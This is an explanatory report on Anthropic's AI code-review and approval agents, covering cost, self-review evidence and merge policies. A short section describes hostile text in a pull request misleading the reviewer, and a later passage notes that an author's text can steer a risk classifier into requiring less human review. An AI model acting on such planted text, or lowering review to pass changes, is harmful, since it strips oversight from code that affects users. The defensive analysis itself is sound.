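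Li and colleagues take this as evidence that current AI reviewers give poor feedback. The difference in merge rates only weakly supports that, because projects may leave a PR to the AI reviewer when nobody is interested in it, and such a PR is unlikely to be merged however good the comments are. The noise figure is more direct evidence, but it covers only rejected PRs.

*CodeReviewBench* defines recall as the percentage of issues addressed by developers that the AI reviewer had also raised. This measure leaves out bugs that everyone overlooked. If neither the reviewer nor the developers notice that a retry can charge a customer twice, recall for that PR may still be 100%.

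A team can get around this by testing Code Review on its own past bugs. It could collect 30 bugs that reached its customers, recreate the PRs that introduced them and run Code Review on each PR. The code would be private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the fixes, and the bugs would be ones that mattered to the business. If Claude found 12 of the 30, the team would estimate its recall on such bugs at 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 58%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would directly measure how well the hosted service finds the kind of bug the team is paying to catch.

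## What does a review cost, and when is it worth the price?

At launch, an average review cost $15 to $25 on top of the customer's subscription. Anthropic bills each review by the tokens used, and reviews don't draw on the usage included in a plan. In June 2026, an Enterprise seat cost $20 a month before usage, so an average review cost about as much as a month's seat.

### What drives the price

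In this kind of work, the model reads more tokens than it writes. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* shows a sample Claude Code session that cost $0.55 and used about a million tokens. Claude wrote only 5,300 of them. Another 940,000 were cache reads, which are tokens the model had already processed and could reread at a lower price. A $20 review would cost as much as about 36 such sessions.

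According to Anthropic, the price of a review rises with the size of the PR, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected bugs to verify. A bigger PR takes longer to read and gets more agents. In a complex codebase, the agents open more files to find out what a changed line affects.

The third factor is harder to predict because the customer also pays to check false alarms that never appear on the PR. Suppose a review uses five agents that cost $2 each, and checking one suspected bug costs $0.50. If the agents suspect four bugs, the review costs $12. If they suspect 20, it costs $20, even if the verifiers reject 16 of them and the developer sees the same four comments.

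How often Claude reviews each PR can matter more than any of these. Take a team that opens 40 PRs a week, with four pushes to each, and pays $20 per review:

| What Claude reviews | Reviews per week | Cost per week | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 PRs that touch payments or logins | 10 | $200 | $10,400 |
| Every PR, once | 40 | $800 | $41,600 |
| Every PR when it opens and again before the merge | 80 | $1,600 | $83,200 |
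| Every push | 160 | $3,200 | $166,400 |

The last row assumes that a repeat review costs as much as the first. At $20 a round, the Claude Code team's PR that went through more than 50 rounds would have cost over $1,000 to review. Claude Ship could also add rounds, because its fixing agent pushes its own corrections. In a repository set to review every push, each correction would presumably start another paid review.

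Reviewing code can cost more than having Claude write it. Anthropic says Claude Code costs enterprise customers an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month. If the team in the table has ten developers, one review per PR costs about $350 per developer per month, and reviewing every push costs nearly $1,400.

### Keeping the bill down

An administrator can set a monthly limit for the whole organization and switch the service on or off for each repository. When spending reaches the limit, reviews stop until the next billing period or until an administrator raises the limit, according to Anthropic. At $20 per review, a $2,000 limit gives the team in the table 100 reviews. These last two and a half weeks if Claude reviews each PR once, but run out on the fourth working day if it reviews every push.

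A monthly limit prevents a surprise bill, but it's a poor way to ration reviews. Reviews of minor changes, such as typo fixes on a help page, can use up the limit before someone changes the payment code at the end of the month. It's better to spend the same money on reviews for selected repositories, or to request reviews by hand for risky PRs. The choice should depend on what the code does rather than the size of the change, since the authentication bug in Anthropic's announcement came from a one-line diff.

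Anthropic shows administrators the average cost per review in each repository, so a team can try the service on one project before paying for it everywhere. The breakdown by repository uses list prices, before any discounts or credits, and leaves out reviews that Claude didn't post, so the invoice may differ.

### What changed at general availability

By general availability on October 15, 2026, most reviews took 6 to 10 minutes, which 林 describes as about three times as fast as the preview. Preview reviews averaged 20 minutes, so a review that takes 6 to 10 minutes is 2 to 3.3 times as fast. But the new figure covers only "most" reviews, and a few very long ones could keep the new average above 10 minutes.

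The shorter wait helps most when a PR needs several rounds of review. Four reviews in a row used to take 80 minutes and now take 24 to 40. The faster reviews may not be cheaper, though. If Anthropic sped them up by running more agents at once, each review may use at least as many tokens as before.

The March price of $15 to $25 per review may be out of date. Anthropic's documentation still listed it in late October, but the same page also called the service a research preview and gave the old average review time of 20 minutes. Anthropic evidently hadn't updated the page for general availability, so the listed price is weak evidence of what a review costs now. Customers can get a better estimate from the average cost of their own reviews.

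The price also depends on the review level. Anthropic's November 23 announcement of Claude Ship lists three levels (Quick, Standard and Deep), which customers can set for each repository. 林's report on general availability doesn't mention them, so Anthropic may have added them after October 15. A deeper review presumably uses more tokens and costs more. A team could use Deep for its payment service and Quick for its help pages, then compare the average costs.

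Anthropic also offered free credits. 林 reports that eligible Enterprise organizations could claim between $10,000 and $50,000 for Code Review from October 15, 2026 to January 15, 2027, enough for 500 to 2,500 reviews at $20 each. By November, Anthropic was describing the offer as at least $10,000 in Claude Ship credits, which customers must use within 30 days of claiming them.

A small team may not use all of a $10,000 credit in the 30 days before it expires. The team in the table would spend about $3,400 with one review per PR, but about $13,700 with a review after every push. The deadline gives customers a reason to try the most expensive setting while it's free, and they should check which setting is on when the credits run out.

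The blog post *Anthropic's code review push looks useful* (claudenews, 2026) points out that the offer excludes companies on GitHub Enterprise Cloud with data residency, which keeps a company's code in a chosen region. These companies can use Code Review but have to pay for it from the start. According to the post, many European companies choose data residency.

### Is the price too high?

Some developers had doubts about the price at launch, and TechRadar warned in the headline of *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* that the service "might cost you more than you'd hope". In October, claudenews argued that the service could quickly become expensive for active repositories once the free credits ran out.

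One defense of the price is that it reflects what tokens cost. Many AI tools charge a flat monthly fee, so light users or the company's investors can subsidize heavy users. Code Review has no flat fee, so customers see what a long review costs. Enterprise customers already pay by the token for their other Claude usage, so this billing is familiar to them.

This explains why the price is high compared with a subscription, but it doesn't show that a review needs so many tokens. The number depends heavily on the design, as Li, Dam and Ahmed found when they compared single agents with teams. GitHub cut the cost of Copilot's reviews by about 20%, with no loss of quality in its tests, by replacing its custom file-exploration tools with standard search tools and adjusting the reviewer's instructions. Customers who pay by the token pay for any inefficiency in the design, but they benefit if Anthropic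 removes it and passes on the saving.

Cheaper tokens would also lower the cost of a review. claudenews mentions a cut in Anthropic's price for cache reads, which the company said could save up to about 45% on highly agentic work. Code Review might benefit more than most services, because several agents read much of the same code. The savings depend on whether the agents can share a cache.

### How rivals charge

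Prices are hard to compare because the companies sell reviews in different ways. GitHub lets organizations choose a default depth for Copilot's reviews and override it for individual repositories, much like Anthropic's levels. GitHub's 20% saving is a change in cost, not a price, and it may not lower customers' bills. The $3 budget in GitHub's benchmark gives a rough idea of scale, but it was a test limit rather than a customer charge.

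CodeRabbit lets developers install its reviewer for free on GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps. Enterprises can also buy it through Anthropic's Claude Marketplace and get a single invoice for both companies' products. Anthropic therefore sells a direct competitor to its own reviewer, which makes it easier for customers to try both. Teams on Bitbucket or Azure DevOps can use CodeRabbit but not Anthropic's hosted Code Review.

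The best way to compare reviewers, including OpenAI's Codex, is to run them on the same PRs and divide each one's bill by the number of real bugs developers fixed because of its reviews. A reviewer that costs $3 per PR and leads to a fix on one PR in 50 costs $150 per fix. One that costs $20 per PR and leads to a fix on one PR in five costs $100 per fix.

### When a review pays for itself

If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of her work. Suppose she normally spends 30 minutes reviewing a colleague's PR. If Claude's review lets her do the job equally well in 18 minutes, it covers its cost even if it catches no bugs she would have missed. If she still reads everything as carefully as before, it saves no time and is worth the price only if it prevents enough bugs.

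A review that costs $20 breaks even when

share of reviews that prevent a bug × average cost of that bug = $20

The share needed depends heavily on what a bug costs once it reaches users:

| Average cost of a bug | Share of PRs, at one review each ($20) | Share of PRs, at four reviews each ($80) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4% | 16% |
| $2,000 | 1% | 4% |
| $10,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| $100,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% |

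A review prevents an incident only if it catches a bug that would otherwise have reached users. If Claude reports a crash that the tests or a colleague would have caught anyway, it just saves a little time.

A team that tests Code Review on its own past bugs can use the result to estimate what it would pay to prevent each bug. Suppose the team in the table, which opens 2,080 PRs a year, had 30 bugs reach its customers in that time, and Claude finds 12 of them in the test. Reviewing each PR once would have cost $41,600 and, if developers had fixed all 12, prevented 12 bugs at about $3,500 each. Because the test covers only 30 bugs, the true cost per bug could plausibly be anywhere from about $2,400 to $5,500.

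If Claude had reviewed every push, preventing the same 12 bugs would have cost nearly $13,900 each. The extra reviews might have caught a few more, including mistakes in the corrections. But the three later reviews of each PR cost $124,800 a year in total, so to match the first review's $3,500 per bug, they would have to prevent about 36 more bugs, and only 18 remain. Reviewing every push could still be worthwhile for this team if those bugs are very expensive.

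Developers' time adds to the cost. If they spend an average of 10 minutes on each review's comments, that time is worth about $17, which raises the cost per prevented bug from $3,500 to nearly $6,400. On PRs of over 1,000 lines, where Anthropic's reviews averaged 7.5 findings, spending five minutes on each finding would cost $62.50, more than the average price of the review.

The decision also depends on what else the team could use. Suppose a $3 reviewer would prevent a bug on 1% of PRs and Code Review, at $20, would prevent one on 1.3%. If the average bug costs $2,000, Code Review would pay for itself compared with no AI reviewer. But compared with the cheaper tool, it costs $17 more per PR to prevent bugs on an extra 0.3% of PRs, which is worthwhile only if the average bug costs more than about $5,700.

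That average is hard to estimate because a few bugs cause most of the damage. If 99 bugs cost $200 each and one costs $300,000, the average is about $3,200. A small team could pay for reviews for years without encountering the expensive bug. For such a team, Code Review is a bit like insurance, except that it may fail to catch that bug.

Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for a typical customer. The most important missing figure is the share of reviews that prevent a bug from reaching users. The average cost of those bugs, the time developers spend on Claude's comments, and any time human reviewers save are also unpublished. When VentureBeat asked Anthropic how many bugs the service caught per dollar and how many developer hours it saved, a spokesperson gave no specific figures.

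## Can Claude be trusted to review code that Claude wrote?

A review is worth less if the reviewer tends to miss the same bugs as the author. Soon after Code Review launched, InfoQ quoted a user called @rohini, who objected that Claude was both writing the code and reviewing it: "This does not even meet minimum safety standard." The developer paddo made the same objection at greater length in October 2026, in response to Anthropic's description of how the Claude Code team works. Claude writes most of that team's code, and every AI reviewer is also Claude.

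### The objection

A model's mistakes come largely from its training, so a reviewer with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. Its approval adds less assurance than that of a second person, who has learned from different projects and failures.

How likely Claude is to catch a mistake in code it wrote depends on why it made the mistake. Suppose Claude wrote the online shop's retry function, which can charge a customer twice. If its training led it to treat a repeated payment request as harmless, a Claude reviewer will probably do the same. But if Claude never opened the file that creates a new key for each attempt, a reviewer that opens it can catch the bug, even with identical training.

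Nobody has published how Claude's bugs divide between misconceptions, like the belief about repeated requests, and oversights, like the unopened file. Suppose 100 of 1,000 PRs contain a serious bug, half of them from each cause. A reviewer who catches 60% of both kinds leaves 40 bugs, so 4.3% of the PRs that pass are faulty. A reviewer who catches 60% of the oversights but none of the misconceptions leaves 70, so 7.2% are faulty. Without any review, 10% would be. On these numbers, shared training would halve the number of bugs the review catches, from 60 to 30.

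### Starting without the author's reasoning

One argument for trusting Claude to review its own code is that the reviewer starts with a fresh context. It sees the finished code but not the conversation that produced it, so it has no earlier reasoning to defend.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The team, which included two Anthropic researchers, had models write fixes for bugs in real projects and rate each fix's correctness from 0 to 10. Models gave some ratings in the same conversation where they had written the fix, and others in a new conversation where the fix came from the user. The projects' tests showed which fixes worked.

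When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The model was most lenient toward broken fixes. Telling a model that it had written the fix did not cause the bias by itself, so a Claude reviewer that recognizes Claude's work in a PR won't necessarily be lenient toward it.

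The benefit may be smaller when a reviewer has to find particular errors instead of giving an overall rating. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 found errors planted in its own work. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reviewing code in a fresh context can make Claude less lenient and help it catch oversights, but it can't correct a misconception Claude learned in training.

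### Recognizing a bug and avoiding one

Recognizing a bug can also be easier than avoiding it. To write a safe retry function, Claude has to realize without prompting that a reply might be lost. A reviewer told to look for edge cases has a narrower job, and a missing reply is one of the obvious cases to check.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supports this. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Making a model continue with a word that signals a correction reduced this failure rate by 89.3%. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix many of these errors but didn't apply it, and a second look by the same model is useful in that situation.

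Anthropic's verification step does less to answer the objection. Anthropic said in November 2026 that Code Review checks its findings "adversarially", which presumably means that the verifiers try to disprove them. That should remove false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that every search agent missed.

### What tests and builds add

Tests and builds provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If a function crashes during a test, the test fails even if Claude considers the function correct. According to Wang, before a PR exists, the Claude Code team gives Claude a check it can run, such as tests, a build or a comparison of a screenshot with the design, and asks it to show the output.

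Passing tests are weaker evidence if Claude also wrote the tests. Suppose Claude writes a function that retries payments, wrongly assuming that the payment provider ignores repeated requests. It might then test the function with a simulated provider that ignores them, and the function would pass. The real provider would still charge the customer twice. Testing the function in the provider's own test environment would expose the mistake, and so might a test that a colleague wrote after an earlier incident.

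### Models from different companies also share mistakes

Research on correlated errors supports the premise that models repeat each other's mistakes, but it also weakens the case for using another company's model instead of Claude. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* estimated that sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points in a collection of 349 models, but by only 2.2 points in a collection of 71, where the average rate was 60%. Most of the agreement therefore also occurred between models from different companies.

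The figures are for different models from one company. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, its errors in the two roles would probably overlap more, although random variation and different instructions would keep the overlap from being complete.

The researchers also had models grade other models' answers by checking them against each grader's own answers. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A code reviewer could similarly approve a faulty solution because it would have written the same one.

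*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even stronger overlap in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 questions about future events, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. GPT-4o and Claude had the most similar errors, at 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If the same were true of code review, a second person would add much more than a second model. But forecasting is a very different task from code review, where the reviewer can look up facts in the code instead of having to predict them.

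Human programmers' errors aren't fully independent either. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, a classic study of software reliability, people separately wrote programs to the same specification, and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisited the question with AI agents, whose failures fell into a small number of bug families that reappeared across different agents and programming languages. Some parts of a task are hard, and changing the author or the reviewer may not help with those.

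### Do models favor their own code?

A model could also know that its code is worse than the alternative and still prefer it. Early studies found that language models tend to rate their own output above others'. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many of these studies did not separate bias from real differences in quality, since a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right.

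*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by using tasks with checkable answers, including short programs that either pass their tests or fail. Eleven models acted as judges, each comparing its own answers with those of seven other models without being told which model had written each answer.

Models that wrote better code were also better at judging it, with a correlation of 0.90. When the two largest models chose their own answers on the code and general-knowledge tasks, they were right 81% to 89% of the time. The bias appeared when the judge's own program was wrong and the other was right. Large models still chose their own program in roughly 50% to 75% of those cases. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

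None of the judges was a Claude model, and Code Review looks for faults in a single diff rather than choosing between rival programs. The more relevant result is that judges did badly on problems they had got wrong themselves, which fits the idea of shared misconceptions.

The latest evidence also gives less reason to worry about self-favoritism. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that language models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If models judge code the same way, a reviewer model from another company could be as lenient toward Claude's code as Claude is.

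### Experiments with a second model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. One model solved a problem and another accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers measured the benefit as follows:

gain from checking = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

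If a model solves 60% of the problems and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

Part of the explanation may be that newer models already check their work as they go, so another check by the same model adds less. In Qwen3, a recent model family, 96% of answers contained phrases such as "let me check", compared with 1% to 2% in two older families. The study included no programming tasks and tested only openly available models, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is for Claude.

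In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each solve 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each program, without being able to run it, and submitted a final version, either unchanged or rewritten. Hidden tests decided whether the final version was correct.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
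|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Codex | None | 71.6% | | |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

Claude's review of its own programs cost an extra 16 cents per problem and left the pass rate unchanged. Codex fixed no more of Claude's faulty programs than Claude did, which suggests that the remaining problems were hard for both models, so the unchanged pass rate may not support the objection. With only ten faulty programs, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the reviewers.

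Codex did worse overall because it replaced working programs with broken ones. This kind of damage should be rarer with Code Review, which only comments on a PR, so a developer can reject a bad suggestion. Contest problems also fit in one file and come with a complete description, so a reviewer of a real PR has more chances to find something the author never read.

Song's experiment gives clearer evidence for using a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. One fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding another Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85, or 56.7%. The totals varied between runs, but every Claude–GPT pair found more errors than any pair of Claude reviews.

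GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer on this material. It found 64 errors by itself, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The automatic scoring might also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English. On the code alone, Claude had the higher F1 score (40.7% versus 37.2%), though Song did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

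A bigger limitation is that Claude planted the errors deliberately. The objection is about mistakes Claude makes without noticing, and it can recognize an error it made on purpose. The experiment is good evidence that different reviewers find different things, but it can't measure how often an author and a reviewer with the same training share a misconception.

### Paddo's log

The most direct evidence about Claude's unintended mistakes comes from paddo, who has another model review changes after Claude. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, Codex, Grok and Gemini produced 597 reviews. Paddo could match 51 of them to a change that Claude had already reviewed and passed. Claude then checked each new finding against the code.

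| Result | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Second model reviewed a change after Claude | 51 |
| At least one finding held up | 45 |
| At least one serious bug | 29 |

The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs. In one case, a mistake in how a program handled file paths let one user read another's files. In another, a safety check before a release accepted an empty list of passwords and keys, so the program kept using old ones. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded them.

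Claude confirmed bugs that it had previously missed, which suggests that it could recognize them once another model pointed them out. Many were probably oversights, and another Claude review might have caught some of them. Paddo's log has no count of what a second Claude review would have found, so the benefit of using a different model can't be separated from the benefit of reviewing the code twice.

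The 51 reviews are also a narrow sample. All the changes came from one developer's projects, and the serious bugs came from about ten changes. One large PR accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious bug. Paddo also used a small model to extract the counts and checked only some of them by hand.

Separate tests by paddo give a better indication of persistent blind spots. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. An OpenAI model left out the same instruction to users in four attempts. On another change, no company's model passed. These tests measured how well the models write code, but a model that repeats a mistake on every attempt may well miss it as a reviewer.

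A fairer trial would have Claude review changes it had already passed, and have a different model review the same changes with the same budget. People or tests would then decide which findings were real. Until someone does this, a rough guide is the two-model setup's lead of about five percentage points in GitHub's benchmark, which is much smaller than the gain you might infer from paddo's log.

A team can reasonably add a second model to review code where a bug would do serious damage, especially if something checks the model's findings before developers see them. The second model doesn't replace a person who understands what the change is for, and the Claude Code team still requires human approval for its riskiest changes.

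### Hostile text in a pull request

Code Review has access to the repository and reads text that outsiders may have written, so hostile text in a PR could mislead it. This risk applies whichever company's model does the review.

Anthropic's rules limit the exposure. Someone with write access has to request each review of a PR from a fork, so that person can look at the contents first. According to Anthropic, this also applies to changes the outsider pushes later. A PR also can't change the REVIEW.md rules for its own review.

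A misled review can't approve or merge a PR by itself. Its findings matter more on a team that uses Claude Ship, because the approval agent can consider them. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

### Permissions and data

To review a PR, Claude needs permission to read the repository and write to PRs and checks. The GitHub app requests broader permissions because other Claude features also use it. For example, the Claude Code GitHub Action relies on permission to read and write repository contents, issues and PRs, according to Anthropic. A customer who wants only reviews therefore also gives the app permission to change code. During installation, an administrator can limit the possible damage by restricting the app to selected repositories.

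In late October 2026, Anthropic's documentation still excluded organizations with Zero Data Retention from Code Review, which suggests that the service has to keep some customer data for at least a while. It also excluded organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. Anthropic's business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires when a supplier handles patient data, doesn't cover Code Review. A hospital's software team should therefore check that its code and test files contain no patient records before considering the service.

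Because that page was out of date, some of these limits may have changed at general availability. The page also doesn't specify when Anthropic deletes the code it has reviewed. A company that needs a fixed deletion date should ask for one in writing before connecting a private repository.

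## Who decides what gets merged?

In March 2026, Anthropic said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". Code Review commented on changes, and people decided whether to merge them. By the end of November, Claude could approve some changes itself. 凤凰网's *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026) reported the reversal. Its title translates roughly as "Claude can now approve code by itself! Eight months ago that was still people's business."

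Code Review still can't approve anything. A separate agent, Claude Approvals, can, but only where a team's written policy allows it. Before Anthropic offered Claude Approvals to customers, the Claude Code team had cut back human approval in its own repositories, using a process it described on October 15.

### How the Claude Code team merges a change

According to Wang, the team thinks that whether a person has read the code is an imprecise measure of safety. It prefers to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch the problem. Each change goes through several stages:

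| Stage | What happens | What stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the PR | Claude runs the tests, build and linter, and a second agent reviews the diff | Nothing formal; Claude fixes what it finds |
| CI | Linting, type checks, tests on several platforms, build and packaging | A failed required check |
| AI review | Agents look for bugs and verifiers vote on them | An open finding |
| Security review | A separate pass looks for security problems | An open finding |
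| Human approval | A classifier asks for zero, one or two people | A missing approval |
| Merge queue | CI checks run again on the latest main codebase with the change applied | A failed check |
| Release | Employees get the change first, then the public in stages | The team turns the feature off or reverts the PR |

The classifier is a model that judges how risky each change is. A documentation change needs no human approval, while a high-risk change needs approval from two people (claudenews, 2026, *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*).

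Some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and the CI files, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Reverting is a poor remedy for a mistake in any of these. It doesn't refund overcharged customers. If a bug stops the auto-updater from installing new versions, the corrected version may never reach users. A bad edit to the CI files can switch off the check that would have caught the next mistake.

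The merge queue catches changes that work separately but not together. Suppose one developer on the online shop renames the function `charge` to `charge_card`, while another writes a new page that calls `charge`. Both PRs pass CI because each is correct for the codebase it started from. If both merge, the new page calls a function that no longer exists. The queue catches this by testing the second PR on top of the first.

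After the merge, the team puts the change behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get the change first, followed by users on the "latest" channel, who get new versions early, and later by those on the "stable" channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems.

The team wants most PRs to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents. If that human is the author, the change merges without human review in the usual sense. The team tracks how many people approve each PR, how many comments they write and how long PRs wait for them. It treats the revert and incident rates as a limit on how far it can reduce human review, since time saved on review is no gain if people spend it repairing bad code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process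 for Claude Code* (2026) describes much the same aim.

### More merges and a smaller share of reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of PRs merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The process as a whole evidently handled the extra volume, at least by this measure.

The total number of reverts may still have gone up. Suppose the team merged 1,000 PRs in June and reverted 50, or 5%. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, that would be 60 reverts. The average change would be safer, but users would encounter more bad ones. With twice as many merges, the revert rate would have to fall by half to keep the total the same.

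凤凰网 links the fall in reverts to AI review, and cites the rise from 16% to 54% in the share of PRs with substantive comments. But that rise had already happened by March, so it can't explain a fall that began in June. Anthropic's claim is more limited: it describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process".

The other layers could account for much of the improvement, and so could better models. By late September, paddo was writing about Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model with a strong reputation for coding. If Claude wrote fewer bugs, the team would have had less to revert even with the same reviews. claudenews suggests that the team may also have become better at choosing low-risk work for agents, and that flags may hide some failures before they show up as incidents.

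Smaller PRs could produce both results without any improvement. If a team split every PR in two without changing the code, it would merge twice as many PRs, and the share it had to revert would fall by half, provided each fault ended up in only one of the two halves. Nothing suggests that the Claude Code team did this on purpose, but the two published figures don't rule out a shift toward smaller changes.

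The revert count also leaves out many faults. The team can deal with a bad change without reverting it, by turning off a flag or fixing the bug in a new PR. Bugs that nobody has noticed aren't counted either. PRs merged at the end of September had been in use for only about two weeks when Anthropic published the figures, while those from June had been in use for more than three months. Unless the team counted only reverts within a fixed number of days, the later PRs had less time to be reverted.

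### Claude Ship

On November 23, Anthropic released a similar set of tools for customers, called Claude Ship. It combines Code Review with two agents in beta, PR Steward and Claude Approvals. GitHub had already given Copilot the ability to approve code in September, according to the German site KIberblick.

On an open PR, PR Steward repairs failing CI checks, resolves merge conflicts and responds to comments from Code Review, other tools or people. After each push, it posts a comment saying what it changed and how to undo it. A developer can give it instructions by writing `@claude` in a comment, or stop it by writing `@claude stop`. Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge PRs.

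PR Steward can change code that a person has already approved. If it resolves a conflict in a PR after a colleague approves it, the approval then covers lines that the colleague has never seen. GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when someone pushes new code, and a team that relies on human approval should turn it on before letting an agent push fixes.

Individual developers can get similar help by running `/ship` in Claude Code, even if their company hasn't turned on Claude Ship. According to Osmani, the command opens a PR, reviews it, fixes the findings that Claude considers valid and watches the PR for up to seven days. It won't commit changes to files that set rules, such as CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md, so the developer has to commit those.

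Claude Approvals follows a policy file, `.claude/approvals.yml`, in the main codebase. Each rule lists files or folders and sets a verdict, which determines whether Claude approves, only comments or blocks, and how many "seats" people have to fill. When several rules match a PR, the strictest verdict applies. Claude Approvals then adds a check to the PR that shows who still has to approve, and Claude posts an approving review if the policy allows it.

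A rule can also have conditions based on facts about the PR, such as the number of changed lines, the author or the target branch, or on classifier outputs, such as a model's assessment of how risky the change is. Conditions can't use CI results, so a team has to keep CI as a separate requirement in GitHub.

### A help page and a login change

Suppose the online shop writes these rules, based on the format in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*:

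```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: enforce
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude may approve changes to help pages."
    paths: ["help/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "Login code takes two people."
    paths: ["login/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

A developer corrects a help page that still promises free delivery on orders "over $50" so that it says "$50 or more". Only the first rule applies. She has permission to change the repository, so as the author she can be the one person the rule requires. Claude approves the change. If GitHub requires one approving review before a merge, Claude's can count, and the correction can be merged without anyone else reading it.

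The next day she changes how long a customer stays logged in. The second rule requires two people, and she counts as one. The check shows as waiting for human review, with one of two seats filled. Claude can comment on the code but can't approve it, so a colleague has to read the change.

If she had put both edits in one PR, the stricter rule would have applied to both, so the help page would have had to wait for the colleague too. Opening a separate PR for each edit would be quicker.

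The `advisory` lines keep Code Review running automatically on these files. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review by itself, so without those lines Claude could approve an unreviewed help page. The lines don't make Claude's approval depend on the review's result, so a more careful team would add a condition that lets Claude approve only when Code Review passes.

Counting the author as one of the people makes sense if she wrote the code or read it closely. But Claude may have written it, and `/ship` opens the PR in the developer's name, so she would presumably count even if she had never looked at the diff. If the policy requires only one person, it would then record one person in the loop when nobody had read the change. A team can choose not to count authors, and it probably should for any code where a mistake could do serious damage.

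None of this blocks a merge until the team requires the Claude Approvals check in GitHub. As 凤凰网 points out, whether a change goes in still depends on the developer's permissions and GitHub's branch protection, the settings for what a PR needs before it can merge. Once an organization has completed the setup, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main codebase can start using Claude Approvals. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off everywhere.

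### What the starter policy leaves open

*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) supports having a written policy but criticizes the most permissive example Anthropic offers new users. Under that example, Claude approves a PR once Code Review passes, and the PR needs only one seat, which the author fills. When Mawer applied this policy to a real repository, almost every PR that edited a dependency, a CI workflow or an agent's instructions could have merged without anyone but its author looking at it.

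Claude Approvals always asks for a person on changes to a short list of files, including its own policy and the REVIEW.md in the top folder. The list leaves out CLAUDE.md and `.github/`, the folder that contains GitHub's CI workflows. The Claude Code team always requires a person for its own CI files, so customers who accept the default protection get less than Anthropic gives itself. The shop could close the gap with another rule:

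```yaml
  - purpose: "CI and agent instructions take two people."
    paths: [".github/**", "**/CLAUDE.md", "AGENTS.md", ".mcp.json"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

Mawer also warns that a classifier should be allowed to add reviewers but never remove them. Anthropic's documentation says that text written by a PR's author can influence a classifier's answer and so reduce the review the PR requires. For example, a classifier might require less review for a change to the login code if the author describes it as routine.

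That rule takes a lot of reviewer time. Suppose a team has one person approve every PR, and 50 of its next 1,000 PRs are risky. Suppose also that a classifier correctly sorts 90% of the risky PRs and 90% of the routine ones.

| How the team uses the classifier | Human reviews | Risky PRs that nobody else reads |
|---|---|---|
| To excuse PRs it considers routine | 140 | 5 |
| To add a second person to PRs it considers risky | 1,140 | 0 |

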